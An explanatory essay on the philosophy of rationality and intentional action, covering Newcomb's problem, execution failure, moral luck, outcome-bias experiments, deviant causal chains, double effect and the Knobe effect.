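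An angler who lets every tenth fish slip off the hook in a crowded lake can go home with more fish than one who lands every fish that bites in a nearly empty pond, but the second angler is more skilled. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) stages a debate in which the two-boxer comes to a similar view, concluding that the sign of rationality is long-run wealth creation, not long-run wealth.

A one-boxer will say that the anglers aren't a fair comparison, because neither got his water because of how he fishes. In Newcomb's problem, people have full boxes because the predictor foresaw how they would choose. This is a good answer to the charge that one-boxers are merely lucky. Two-boxers can still say that one-boxers got rich because they were predictable as one-boxers, and that taking one box afterwards added nothing.

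In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis, a two-boxer, asks whether both sides can at least agree that a good enough predictor could arrange for "irrationality" to be "richly pre-rewarded", whatever rationality turns out to be. If they could, the one-boxers' money wouldn't prove that one-boxing is rational. Lewis regretfully concludes that they can't agree, and he calls the result a standoff. One-boxers consider their choice rational because they know it goes with finding a million dollars, so they can't regard it as irrationality that someone has rewarded.

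The argument also supports a conclusion that some of its proponents reject. In the lesion case, people who don't smoke get less cancer on average, and anyone who understands the case can see that in advance. If this were enough to make not smoking rational, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to give up their view that smoking is rational in this case. They avoid this by comparing decision theories, not choices. Someone who smokes because she follows their theory is no more likely to have the lesion than if she had followed another, whereas someone who takes one box because she follows it is much more likely to find the box full.

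Causal decision theorists can agree that it pays to be a one-boxer. Causal decision theory would recommend binding yourself to take one box before the predictor made her prediction, since that would cause her to fill the box. It would not recommend binding yourself not to smoke. If you arrive unbound after the predictor has gone, the theory still recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory that advises people to stop following it when they get the chance is a poor candidate for the correct one. They report that some causal decision theorists accept that rational people may be inconsistent over time in this way.

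If we judge decision theories by how well their followers do, we also have to exclude problems that are rigged against particular theories. A predictor could give a million dollars to everyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to choose in general. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, and not on how she reached her decision. They admit that they can't yet make this precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a functional decision theorist and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the functional decision theorist will always lose, while a follower of causal decision theory might win.

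## What a failed act shows

A functional decision theorist who keeps losing to someone who punishes her copies may have chosen well every time. People can also fail in everyday life without having made a mistake. Suppose three men each live twenty minutes' walk from a station and each misses his train to work.

- *The wrong timetable.* The official timetable gives 8:10, so he leaves at 7:45. But the railway moved the train to 8:00 overnight without telling anyone.
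- *The wrong sum.* He correctly believes that the train goes at 8:10 and that the walk takes twenty minutes. He works out that he can leave at 8:00.
- *The late riser.* He works out correctly that he must leave by 7:50. When his alarm rings at 7:30 he decides to get up now, and then he lies there until 8:00.

A man who misses his train because his timetable was wrong acted on a false belief that he had good reason to hold. A man who misses it because he got a sum wrong reasoned badly, and one who misses it because he got up late carried out his plan badly. Bad execution can also be plain clumsiness, as when a man reaches the station in good time and drops his ticket down a drain. Sometimes an act fails for none of these reasons, as when a sensible throw of a rope happens to fall short.

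| | Actual effects | Expected effects, on the evidence | Expected effects, on his own beliefs | Place in his plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong timetable | Irrational | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| Wrong sum | Irrational | Irrational | Rational, given his answer | Depends on whether we judge the plan too |
| Dropped ticket | Irrational | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| Late riser | Irrational | Irrational | Irrational, if we judge what he did | Irrational |

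If we judge the four men by the actual effects of what they did, we must judge them all alike, even though the man with the wrong timetable could have done better only by ignoring the best information he had. Judging them by their own beliefs instead is too lenient on the man who got his sum wrong, as it was on the man in the garage who mistook petrol for gin.

The late riser is a harder case because the verdict depends on whether expected utility theory applies to choices or to what people do. He chose to get up, so he seems to pass if it applies to choices. But he stayed in bed, which by his own reckoning had worse expected effects, so he fails if it applies to what people do.

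### Staying in bed

Asarnow, in *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, calls the late riser's problem *execution failure*. Four things are true of him:

- He intends to get up now.
- He believes that he intends to.
- He doesn't get up.
- He is able to.

A procrastinator differs from the late riser because he intends only to get up at some point, and an absent-minded man differs because he has lost track of his intention. A man who doesn't know that he became paralysed overnight also intends to get up and fails, but he is unable to get up, and nobody would call him irrational. Asarnow thinks it is obvious that the late riser is irrational and gives no argument for it.

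It is less obvious what makes the late riser irrational. He hasn't abandoned his intention, and he intends exactly what he thinks he ought to do. He isn't neglecting some necessary means, since he thinks of getting up as something he can simply do. He wants to stay in bed, but people often want things that conflict with what they intend, and that usually isn't irrational.

This is a problem for *mentalism*, the view that whether someone is rational depends only on his mind. Imagine the late riser has a twin who makes the same decision at the same moment. If their minds match until the twin's legs start to move, mentalism implies they are equally rational until then, however long one of them has been lying there. Philosophers who follow Aristotle can say that practical reasoning ends in action, so a failure to act is a failure of reasoning. Mentalists can't say this, because whether a man's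 legs move isn't a fact about his mind.

John Broome, a mentalist, denies that execution failure is possible. He holds that an intention to do something is a disposition to do it, and that people do what they are disposed to do unless something prevents them. So if nothing prevented the late riser from getting up, he didn't intend to.

Asarnow replies that a disposition can survive without showing itself. A fragile glass that lands on a pillow doesn't break, but it is still fragile. The late riser's desire to stay in bed may similarly keep a disposition from showing itself. Broome's argument would also imply that intending two incompatible things at once is impossible, whereas most philosophers consider it irrational but possible.

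If execution failure does happen, mentalists need to find a fault in the late riser's mind. Asarnow examines six proposals and finds problems with all of them. One proposal is that his desire to stay in bed is stronger than any motive he has to get up, and that it is irrational to intend one thing while most wanting something incompatible with it. But many philosophers think requirements of rationality apply to intentions, not desires. Another proposal is that he also intends to stay in bed, so his intentions conflict. That may be true of some late risers, but others never decide to stay in bed.

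Volitionalists believe every bodily action requires a mental act of willing. They can say that the late riser hasn't willed himself to get up, so the fault is in his mind. This fits the feeling that he isn't even trying. But many philosophers doubt that acts of willing exist, and a volitionalist still has to explain why someone couldn't will himself to get up and still be held back by his desire to stay in bed.

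Cullity proposes that someone who intends to do something now must believe that he is doing it or trying to. The late riser knows that he is doing neither. But suppose he dozes and comes to believe that he is getting dressed. Cullity holds that he is then at fault only if the belief is unreasonable, and that the fault lies in the belief. Asarnow thinks this misses something whether or not the belief is reasonable, because the man's intention still isn't controlling what he does.

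A sixth proposal builds on that idea. On this view, an intention's function includes getting the agent to act when the time comes, and an agent is irrational whenever one of his intentions fails to perform its function. Asarnow counts this among the more promising proposals but raises two difficulties. The proposal doesn't explain much, since it covers every fault an intention can have. It may also conflict with mentalism, because an intention that performs its function has to send signals from the brain towards the muscles, and it isn't clear that this is a fact about the mind.

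It may be simpler to give up mentalism and accept that rationality covers what people do as well as what they decide. The drawback is smaller than it seems, because the paralysed man's inability would still excuse him.

### What a broken heart is for

An intention can fail to do its job only if it still has that job when it fails. Philosophers of biology have explained how this is possible for organs. In his 1973 paper *Functions*, Larry Wright argued that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, which is useful to doctors, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

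A badly deformed heart may pump no blood, so its own pumping can't explain why it is there. Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book on language and biology, argues that the animal has a heart because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped earlier animals survive and have offspring with hearts like theirs. Pumping is therefore the deformed heart's *proper function*, even if it never pumps. Success need not even be common, since the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs and almost none of them do. We can call the heart defective only because it has this function, which is why a stone that pumps no blood isn't defective.

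An act can also be for something it fails to do, but its purpose comes from what the agent intends. Suppose a man wedges a shoe under a door to hold it open, but the shoe slips and the door slams. The shoe was still there to hold the door open, because he meant it to do that, even if nobody had ever used a shoe this way before. By contrast, on Millikan's account, an organ that appeared through a single mutation and happened to pump blood would have no proper function until animals had inherited it because it pumped blood. Some philosophers consider this an objection to the account.

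Judging an act by its intended function therefore allows the same verdict whether the act works or fails. Proper function is less useful to a theory of rationality, because things without beliefs or aims can have one too. A heart has a proper function, but it isn't irrational when it stops. So even if the late riser's intention has malfunctioned, we would still need to explain why this kind of malfunction is irrational.

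### Attempts

One way to find out what an act was for is to ask what would have disappointed the agent. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff turned this into a test in his 1990 book *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025), Duff held that an agent intends those effects without which she would, at the time she acts, consider her action a failure. A burglar who smashes a window intends to break it, although he has no interest in broken glass, because the blow would have failed if the window had held.

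Duff also gives a definition in which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. She doesn't have to believe that the act will succeed, so a sniper who expects to miss because of the distance still intends to hit her target.

These tests are especially useful for criminal attempts, where the harm that would have completed the crime did not occur. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt if he intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, although an intention to cause really serious injury is enough for murder. If a man fires at his rival and the bullet hits a wall, we apply Duff's test by asking whether he would have considered the shot a failure.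 He would not have if he only wanted to frighten his rival.

Some attempts could never have succeeded. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket still intends to steal, since he himself would count finding it empty as a failure. The 1981 Act makes him guilty of an attempt even though the theft was impossible. In 1986 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the Act in upholding a man named Shivpuri's conviction for an attempt. He had handled a package that he believed contained heroin or cannabis, but it contained snuff or something similarly harmless.

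To do so, the court overruled a decision it had made only a year earlier about a Mrs Ryan, who had bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen, though nobody could prove that it was. Duff's test gives an awkward result here, because Mrs Ryan would hardly have thought her purchase a failure if she had learned that the recorder was legitimate, and would probably have been relieved. But the test concerns effects, and being stolen isn't an effect of buying something. Under the Act, she is treated as having the intention she would have had if the facts had been as she believed.

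An impossible attempt can also be rational. A pickpocket who reaches into a bulging pocket and finds a rolled-up newspaper has acted reasonably on his evidence. A man who sticks pins into a doll to kill his neighbour has not acted reasonably, but by Duff's test he intends the death as much as a poisoner would.

### Gauguin's choice

Under every standard considered so far except actual effects, whether a choice succeeds or fails makes no difference to whether it was rational. Bernard Williams gives the best case that it can. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams holds that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself", and that only failure could show him to be rationally unjustified.

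The case is persuasive because it is hard to say what Gauguin could have relied on instead. He can't find out whether he will be a great painter without devoting years to painting. A rule that lets people abandon their families if they feel sure of their genius would let many bad painters do so. Williams also thinks the choice affects the point of view from which Gauguin will later assess it. If he succeeds, his work will have become so central to his life that he can't wholeheartedly wish he had stayed at home. Callcut, in *Living the life authentic*, says the resulting justification can make sense to Gauguin himself, though not everyone will accept it.

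Williams distinguishes *intrinsic* luck, which comes from the elements of the project itself, from *extrinsic* luck, which comes from outside it. If Gauguin injures his hands on the voyage to Tahiti and can never paint again, his project fails through bad extrinsic luck, and the failure doesn't show that he was wrong to undertake it. If he reaches Tahiti, paints for years and turns out to have no great talent, his bad luck is intrinsic, and on Williams's view he was unjustified.

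*Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang 2018) traces today's debate about moral luck to a 1976 symposium between Williams and Thomas Nagel, although Adam Smith had anticipated the problem in 1759. Kant thought luck should make no difference to moral judgment. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Moral Luck* (Nagel 1979), that a good will that achieved nothing despite the greatest effort would still "sparkle like a jewel". Nagel thinks we often judge otherwise. If two drivers neglect their brakes and only one hits a child in the road, we blame that driver much more.

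Nagel doubts that Gauguin is an example of moral luck. If success doesn't allow Gauguin to justify himself to other people but still determines how he feels about his life, that may only show that his deepest feelings aren't moral ones. If a moral judgment did depend on the result, he could state it before leaving: "If I become a great painter, I will be justified, and if I don't, what I did will be unforgivable." Nagel also accepts that we can assess a decision by what the person could have known at the time, but he thinks there is more to judge than the decision.

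Nagel's reply leaves room for Williams's claim about rational justification. *Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams* attacks the distinction that this claim depends on, arguing that a success due to conditions internal to a project isn't lucky, and that a failure due to something internal isn't just unlucky. If Gauguin succeeds because he is a brilliant painter, it seems odd to say that he got lucky. Someone could answer that he was lucky to be born with the talent, or that he made a lucky guess about it, but neither kind of luck results from his choice.

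This criticism suggests another reading of the case. If Gauguin had no talent, that was already true when he left, and his failure in Tahiti only revealed it. He is then like the man who mistook petrol for gin. In Parfit's terms, he had less reason to go than he thought, but his choice could still have been rational. His lack of talent counts against going, and it would have counted even if he had died before painting anything. This account works less well if the years in Tahiti helped to make him a great painter, because his greatness would then be partly an effect of his choice, though he still couldn't have relied on that greatness when choosing.

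### Outcome bias

People who consider Gauguin's choice already know about his paintings. Psychologists have found that knowing how a decision turned out affects how people rate it, even when the outcome is no evidence of how well the person decided, an effect called *outcome bias*.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments on whether people judge a decision by its outcome. In the first, they gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If we count only years of life, he can expect an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and ten without it. The students rated the decision to operate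 from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student saw several versions, which differed in who made the decision and whether the patient survived.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people. The team, led by Gilad Feldman at the University of Hong Kong, registered its main predictions and analyses in advance and showed each participant only one version. These were the average ratings:

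| Who decided | Result | Baron and Hershey | Aiyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician | Death | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient | Death | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much individual ratings vary. They usually call a *d* above 0.8 large. In the replication, *d* was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Aiyer and colleagues calculate 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in the original, and the 0.21 is uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The original evidence was stronger when all its cases were combined, with a *d* of 0.90. The larger effects in the replication may partly reflect its design. Many of the original students remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them,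 whereas the online participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision.

Baron and Hershey also had 40 people rate decisions about monetary gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, because participants in the medical cases might have assumed the physician knew something they didn't. In one case, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people who read that he gambled rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the decision to take the $200 higher if he would have lost the gamble than if he would have won it. Nobody can have inside information about a fair wheel, so these ratings are better evidence of bias than those in the medical cases.

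In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. One deck was half red, and the proportions of the other were unknown. If the classmate drew from the unknown deck first, switching made more sense after a black card, which suggested that the deck had fewer red cards, than after a red one. But among students who read that the classmate switched and won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again and one became less willing. Among those who read that the classmate switched and lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

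It is less clear how many people consider this a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether results should affect their ratings. Seven said no, but still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 people said they shouldn't take the result into account. When asked whether they should, all four groups gave average answers above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". The 44 who said no also gave higher ratings after a success, with a *d* of 0.64, but that figure is imprecise because the group was small. So the replication is good evidence that results affect ratings, but most of its participants weren't violating a standard they accepted. Some may also have taken "the outcome" to include the risk of death, which does matter to the decision.

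Results may affect ratings partly by drawing attention to particular arguments. In Baron and Hershey's second experiment, with 41 people, those who read that a physician's patient had died gave more weight to the reasons against operating. The same thing may have happened in the replication. When the physician decided, 29 participants raised ethical concerns after a death and 16 after a success, often because they thought the patient should have made the choice. That objection is equally valid after either result. But Baron and Hershey found no shift in attention when the patient decided, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

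### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be a reason to suspect a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decider knew. Suppose 70% of the people who make a certain kind of decision are competent. Competent deciders fail 10% of the time, and the others fail 40% of the time. All we know about a particular decider is that she has just failed.

Out of 100 deciders, 70 are competent, and 7 of them will fail. Of the other 30, 12 will fail. So 7 of the 19 failures come from competent people:

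P(competent | failure) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.07 / 0.19 ≈ 0.37

One failure lowers the probability that she is competent from 70% to about 37%. A success would have raised it only to 78%, because most people usually succeed, competent or not. After one failure, it would take four successes in a row to bring the probability back above 70%, assuming that each result is independent of the others once we know how competent she is.

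The failure is evidence that she may have decided badly, but it can't make a good decision bad. A judge who knows everything she knew, and how she used it, learns nothing more about the quality of her decision from the result. This is why the roulette experiment shows a bias, while someone who changes doctors after a failed operation may be reasoning well.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, later criticised other research for failing to establish that judging by results is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, and that researchers can study such judgments without settling whether they are biased. Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of inferring P from Q and "if P then Q". It would be a fallacy to conclude that someone who failed decided badly just because bad decisions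 often fail. The calculation above avoids this mistake because it also counts the competent people who fail.

The calculation depends on competent people failing less often, which isn't always true. Suppose the best surgeons take the most dangerous cases and lose 40% of their patients, while the others take easy cases and lose 10%. If 70% of surgeons are among the best, a patient's death should raise our estimate of the probability that his surgeon is one of the best from 70% to about 90%.

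## Accidental success and side effects

A good result can mislead someone judging an act as easily as a bad one can. A mediocre surgeon who takes only easy cases loses few patients, and a novice archer sometimes hits the bullseye. The philosopher Ernest Sosa uses the example of an archer to distinguish three judgments about a shot. It is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill, and *apt* if it hits the target because of that skill.

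| Shot | Accurate? | Adroit? | Apt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert aims well and hits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An expert aims well, but a gust carries the arrow wide | No | Yes | No |
| A novice shoots wildly and hits | Yes | No | No |
| An expert aims well, a gust carries the arrow off course, and another gust carries it back | Yes | Yes | No |

The archer whose arrow met two gusts shot skilfully, but she hit the target because the second gust blew the arrow back on course. Hazlett explains in *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations* that Sosa also treats action, perception and knowledge as successes that competence causes "in the right way". It is hard to say what that phrase means.

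A shot can be apt and still be a poor choice. *Epistemic Explanations*, a review of one of Sosa's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions his example of Diana, a huntress who has to judge which shots to take as well as how to take them. Suppose she has one arrow left and sees a distant deer that she has a 10% chance of hitting. If she waits, she has an 80% chance of meeting another deer at a distance from which she has a 60% chance of hitting it, so waiting gives her a 48% chance of a kill (0.8 × 0.6). If she shoots now and hits the deer through skill, the shot is apt, but she should have waited.

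### Luck, intention and credit

Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on whether it succeeds by skill or by luck. Thomas Nadelhoffer asked people about a man who prevents a nuclear explosion by correctly guessing a computer's ten-digit password. There are ten billion possible passwords, so if the explosion would kill a million people, a single guess saves 0.0001 lives on average. The man should still guess if he has nothing better to do with his last seconds. But if he could have used those seconds to push two colleagues into a shelter, guessing was a terrible choice, even though it worked.

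Luck weakens the claim that someone succeeded intentionally more seriously. In 1994 the philosophers Alfred Mele and Paul Moser argued that a success that depends too heavily on luck isn't intentional. Most people seem to agree. In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien compares two men in a shooting contest. One is an expert marksman who hits the target, and the other is a novice whose hands slip but whose wild shot happens to hit it. Both pull the trigger because they want to win, but people are reluctant to say that the novice hit the target intentionally.

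To explain this, Quillien proposes that people call a result intentional if they think the agent's desire for it strongly caused it. A strong cause makes a difference to whether the result happens, and would still have produced it in slightly different circumstances. The novice's desire fails the second condition, because he could easily have wanted to hit the target just as much and missed.

This account predicts that luck matters even when nobody uses skill. In experiments by Ericson and colleagues, which Quillien discusses, a child wants a pink gumball and gets one from a machine that dispenses them at random. People are more willing to say that she got it intentionally if most of the gumballs in the machine were pink. They are also more willing to say so if she could have used a machine full of grey ones instead, since her desire then made more difference to what she got.

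Whether people call an act intentional can depend more on the real odds of success than on the odds the agent believes in. Mele and Cushman described Earl, an excellent bowler who thinks that the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. They are ordinary wooden pins, and he knocks them down easily. Most people said that he did so intentionally. If we judge by his own beliefs, though, bowling at those pins was nearly pointless, so whether it was rational to try depends on different facts from those that make his success intentional.

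A rival view is that people succeed intentionally when they know how to do what they did. This would explain Earl's case, since he knows how to bowl, and also why people deny that a game-show contestant intentionally opened door three when, unknown to him, someone had rigged his button to open that door every time. Quillien has to suggest that people disregard the rigging because it is abnormal. The gumball case supports his account, though, because a child with a better machine doesn't seem to have any know-how that the other child lacks.

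People may also judge a lucky act intentional under one description but not under another. Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that will open one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison. Box eight opens and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but didn't open box eight intentionally, although both had a one in ten chance of happening. Quillien's explanation is that Bill would have lived if Joan hadn't wanted to kill him, whereas box eight might still have opened if she had been hoping for box three.

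The man at the reactor is in a similar position. Most people said that he intentionally prevented the explosion, and he deserves some credit for trying. His luck doesn't make the guess irrational or the rescue unintentional. It only means that he doesn't earn the credit for skill that Sosa's apt archer does.

### The climber and the wild pigs

Luck can also affect how a person's thoughts cause his own movements. Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands open and the other man falls. He didn't choose to let go, nor did he do so intentionally.

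This is a serious problem for the causal theory of action, which owes most to Davidson. The theory was meant to explain how someone can have two reasons for an act and do it for only one of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Larry goes to the barber for a haircut. He would also like a cream soda and believes that the barber sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Davidson's explanation is that Larry's desire for a haircut and his belief that the barber could give him one caused him to go, and his desire for a soda didn't.

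A simple causal theory might therefore say that a bodily movement is an intentional action if a desire and a belief both cause it and make it reasonable. The climber wants to be rid of the weight, believes that opening his hands would achieve this, and his hands open because of that desire and belief. He meets every condition, yet his hands open much as they might if someone had startled him. Requiring an intention as well doesn't help, because, as Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, we can suppose that the climber has just decided to let go and that this decision unnerves him.

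In a case devised by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman has at least fired his gun intentionally, but he hasn't intentionally killed anyone. Philosophers call the climber's case *basic* deviance, because things go wrong between his mind and his movement, and the gunman's case *non-basic* deviance, because things go wrong after the movement.

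Keil notes that the pigs don't affect whether the gunman acted rationally. He deliberated without error, and aiming and pulling the trigger made sense given his beliefs and desires. The climber is different because he never decided to let go, so there is no decision to assess. We could still criticize his nerves or his wish to drop his companion.

A natural repair to the theory, one of many and usually cited to Mele and Moser, requires the result to come about roughly as the agent planned. This excludes the gunman's case, because he didn't plan on a stampede. But almost nothing happens exactly as planned, so we need to know how close the match has to be. If a goalkeeper slightly deflects a striker's shot and it still goes in, the striker scored intentionally, although he hadn't planned on the deflection. Even a perfect match isn't enough, because the climber may have planned only to loosen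 his grip, and he did exactly that without doing it intentionally.

Keil compares plans to novels. Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about whether she has one. The gunman never thought about pigs, so the stampede doesn't contradict anything in his plan. Keil concludes that the gunman can specify his intention and truly say "I didn't mean to do it like that" only once he knows what happened.

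To stop people from saying whatever suits them, Keil borrows Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted in the same way if he had known about the complication. The striker would have. The problem is that the gunman might have too. If he cared only that his enemy died, he might have fired just as willingly knowing that the pigs would do the killing. But he didn't know, so he still didn't kill his enemy intentionally.

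Harry Frankfurt proposed another repair. He thought causal theorists were wrong to look at what happens before an action instead of during it. Someone who acts intentionally guides his movements while he makes them, and the climber doesn't guide his hands. This handles the climber well, but an archer can't guide an arrow once she has released it, and she can still hit the target intentionally. If we require her to guide only her own body, the gunman also meets the requirement, because he aimed and fired under perfect control. Guiding a movement also looks like something an agent does, so a theory that uses it to explain what agents do may be circular.

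Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop instead required sensitivity, meaning that what the agent does has to depend on the content of his intention, so that he would have moved differently if he had intended something different. Other philosophers add that he must respond to new information. The climber would have opened his hands in the same way if the rope had been sticky, or if he had realized that a latch fastened it to his hips. Someone letting go on purpose would have shaken off the sticky rope or undone the latch. In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell offers a related repair, arguing that three well-known deviant cases all violate a rule that a cause must be proportional to its effect. Roughly, the cause should include what mattered to the effect and nothing more. Any equally upsetting thought would have opened the climber's hands, so it hardly mattered that this one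 was about letting go.

Peacocke himself discussed a difficult case for sensitivity. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and moves his limbs to match them. The man's movements depend precisely on what he intends, but the neurophysiologist seems to be the one moving them. Bishop responds by excluding causal routes that pass through another person's decisions. This seems right, but it is an extra condition, and sensitivity doesn't explain why we need it.

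Sensitivity also seems to rule out some genuine actions. Suppose the climber wears a glove that will force his hand open in a moment unless he opens it first. He lets go intentionally, even though his hand would have opened anyway if he had intended to hold on.

Davidson despaired of finding a complete list of conditions. He thought such a list would amount to a strict law connecting mental states with actions, and he believed there were no such laws.

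Philosophers who follow Anscombe conclude instead that causal theories will always face another counterexample. A causal theorist starts with a movement that could have happened without being an action, and a mental state that could have existed without the movement, and looks for a causal relation that makes the two an intentional action. But a cause can nearly always produce its effect by some strange route. Anscombe starts with the whole action. In her example, a man pumping water knows that he is pumping, and why, without having to watch his arms. That knowledge is part of what makes his pumping intentional, and isn't a separate event that set his arms moving. The climber, by contrast, has to learn that his hands are opening in much the same way as his companion does.

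This explains well what is wrong in the climber's case, but intentional action may not always require such knowledge. In Davidson's example, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may doubt that the tenth is coming out, but if it does, he has made ten copies intentionally.

The gunman is a harder case for Anscombe's followers than the climber, because he knows that he is shooting at his enemy. They could reply that when someone is doing something, it is no accident if it later gets done. If you are writing a letter, for example, it is no accident that a letter gets written, whereas the enemy's death was an accident. That is true, but it doesn't explain what made the death an accident, which a theory of deviance is supposed to do.

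### Foreseen and intended effects

Suppose the gunman hits his enemy as he planned, and the noise also sends the pigs through a farmer's crops. If he never noticed the pigs, the damage was an unforeseen side effect. If he saw them, knew what they would do and fired anyway, it was a foreseen one. If he fired partly to ruin the farmer, he intended the damage, so it wasn't a side effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the difference between intending and foreseeing an effect with two bombers. The terror bomber attacks a school because he thinks that killing the children will break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory beside a school, knowing that the explosion will also kill the children. Suppose that each raid will kill the same number of children and shorten the war by a month. The raids then have the same expected effects, and expected utility does not depend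 on whether an effect is an end, a means or a side effect.

Bratman found the difference in how the two men plan. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when the school is full. If he learns that moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has a reason not to move them. The tactical bomber has no such reason. If the children are away on a trip, he won't look for them, and by Duff's test their survival doesn't make his raid a failure.

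Jonathan Bennett objected that the terror bomber doesn't strictly need the children to die. He needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that they are dead, and he might be delighted if they then turned out to be alive. This shows that he doesn't want the deaths for their own sake. But he can make the children seem dead only by killing them, so killing them is still his means.

According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, this difference can matter morally. Roughly, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of achieving something important enough, even if causing the same harm as a means to it would be wrong. Ordinary judgments show a similar tendency. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two replications of an earlier experiment, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. Participants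 judged acts that did harm as a by-product to be more moral than acts that did it directly, with an effect size (*d*) a little under 0.5 in each group. Neither the doctrine nor the experiment implies that the terror bomber is less rational, since both raids may be equally good ways of shortening the war.

### The chairman

The tactical bomber doesn't intend to kill the children, but he might still kill them intentionally. Mele used to hold that nobody brings about a side effect intentionally, while Bratman thought people sometimes do. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked people in a Manhattan park whether side effects are brought about intentionally.

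Joshua Knobe gave 78 people one of two stories at random. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment suffers. The other story is identical except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally.

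Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. In one version, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends his men into the line of fire. In the other, he moves them out of it. This time 77% called the harm intentional, and 30% called the benefit intentional. Across the two experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 for blame when he did harm and 1.4 for praise when he did good.

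The result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two successful ones. One of them, in *Many Labs 2* by Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), found a *d* of 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. An exception is a study from Iran, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, whose title refers to testing how well the effect replicates. It gave 16 scenarios to 416 university students and found the asymmetry in none of them. Only 26 students read each scenario, but at Knobe's percentages about 21 of 26 would have called a harm intentional and only 6 of 26 a benefit, a difference that would have been hard to miss. Both the scenarios and the participants differed from Knobe's, so either could explain the failure.

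Researchers disagree about what the asymmetry means. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. Knobe concluded that moral considerations help determine how people use the word "intentionally". Another explanation is that people want to blame the chairman and stretch the word to do so. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed that people use the word to communicate blame, because "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse.

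Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, gives an example that blame can't easily explain. A thirsty man orders the largest smoothie in the shop. If the cashier tells him that it now costs a dollar more, and he says he doesn't care, people tend to say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, though nobody blames him for it. If she tells him that it comes in a commemorative cup, and he says he doesn't care, they are much less inclined to say that he got the cup intentionally. Machery suggests that people think an agent intentionally takes on foreseen costs to gain a benefit, and that they treat the harm to the environment as such a cost.

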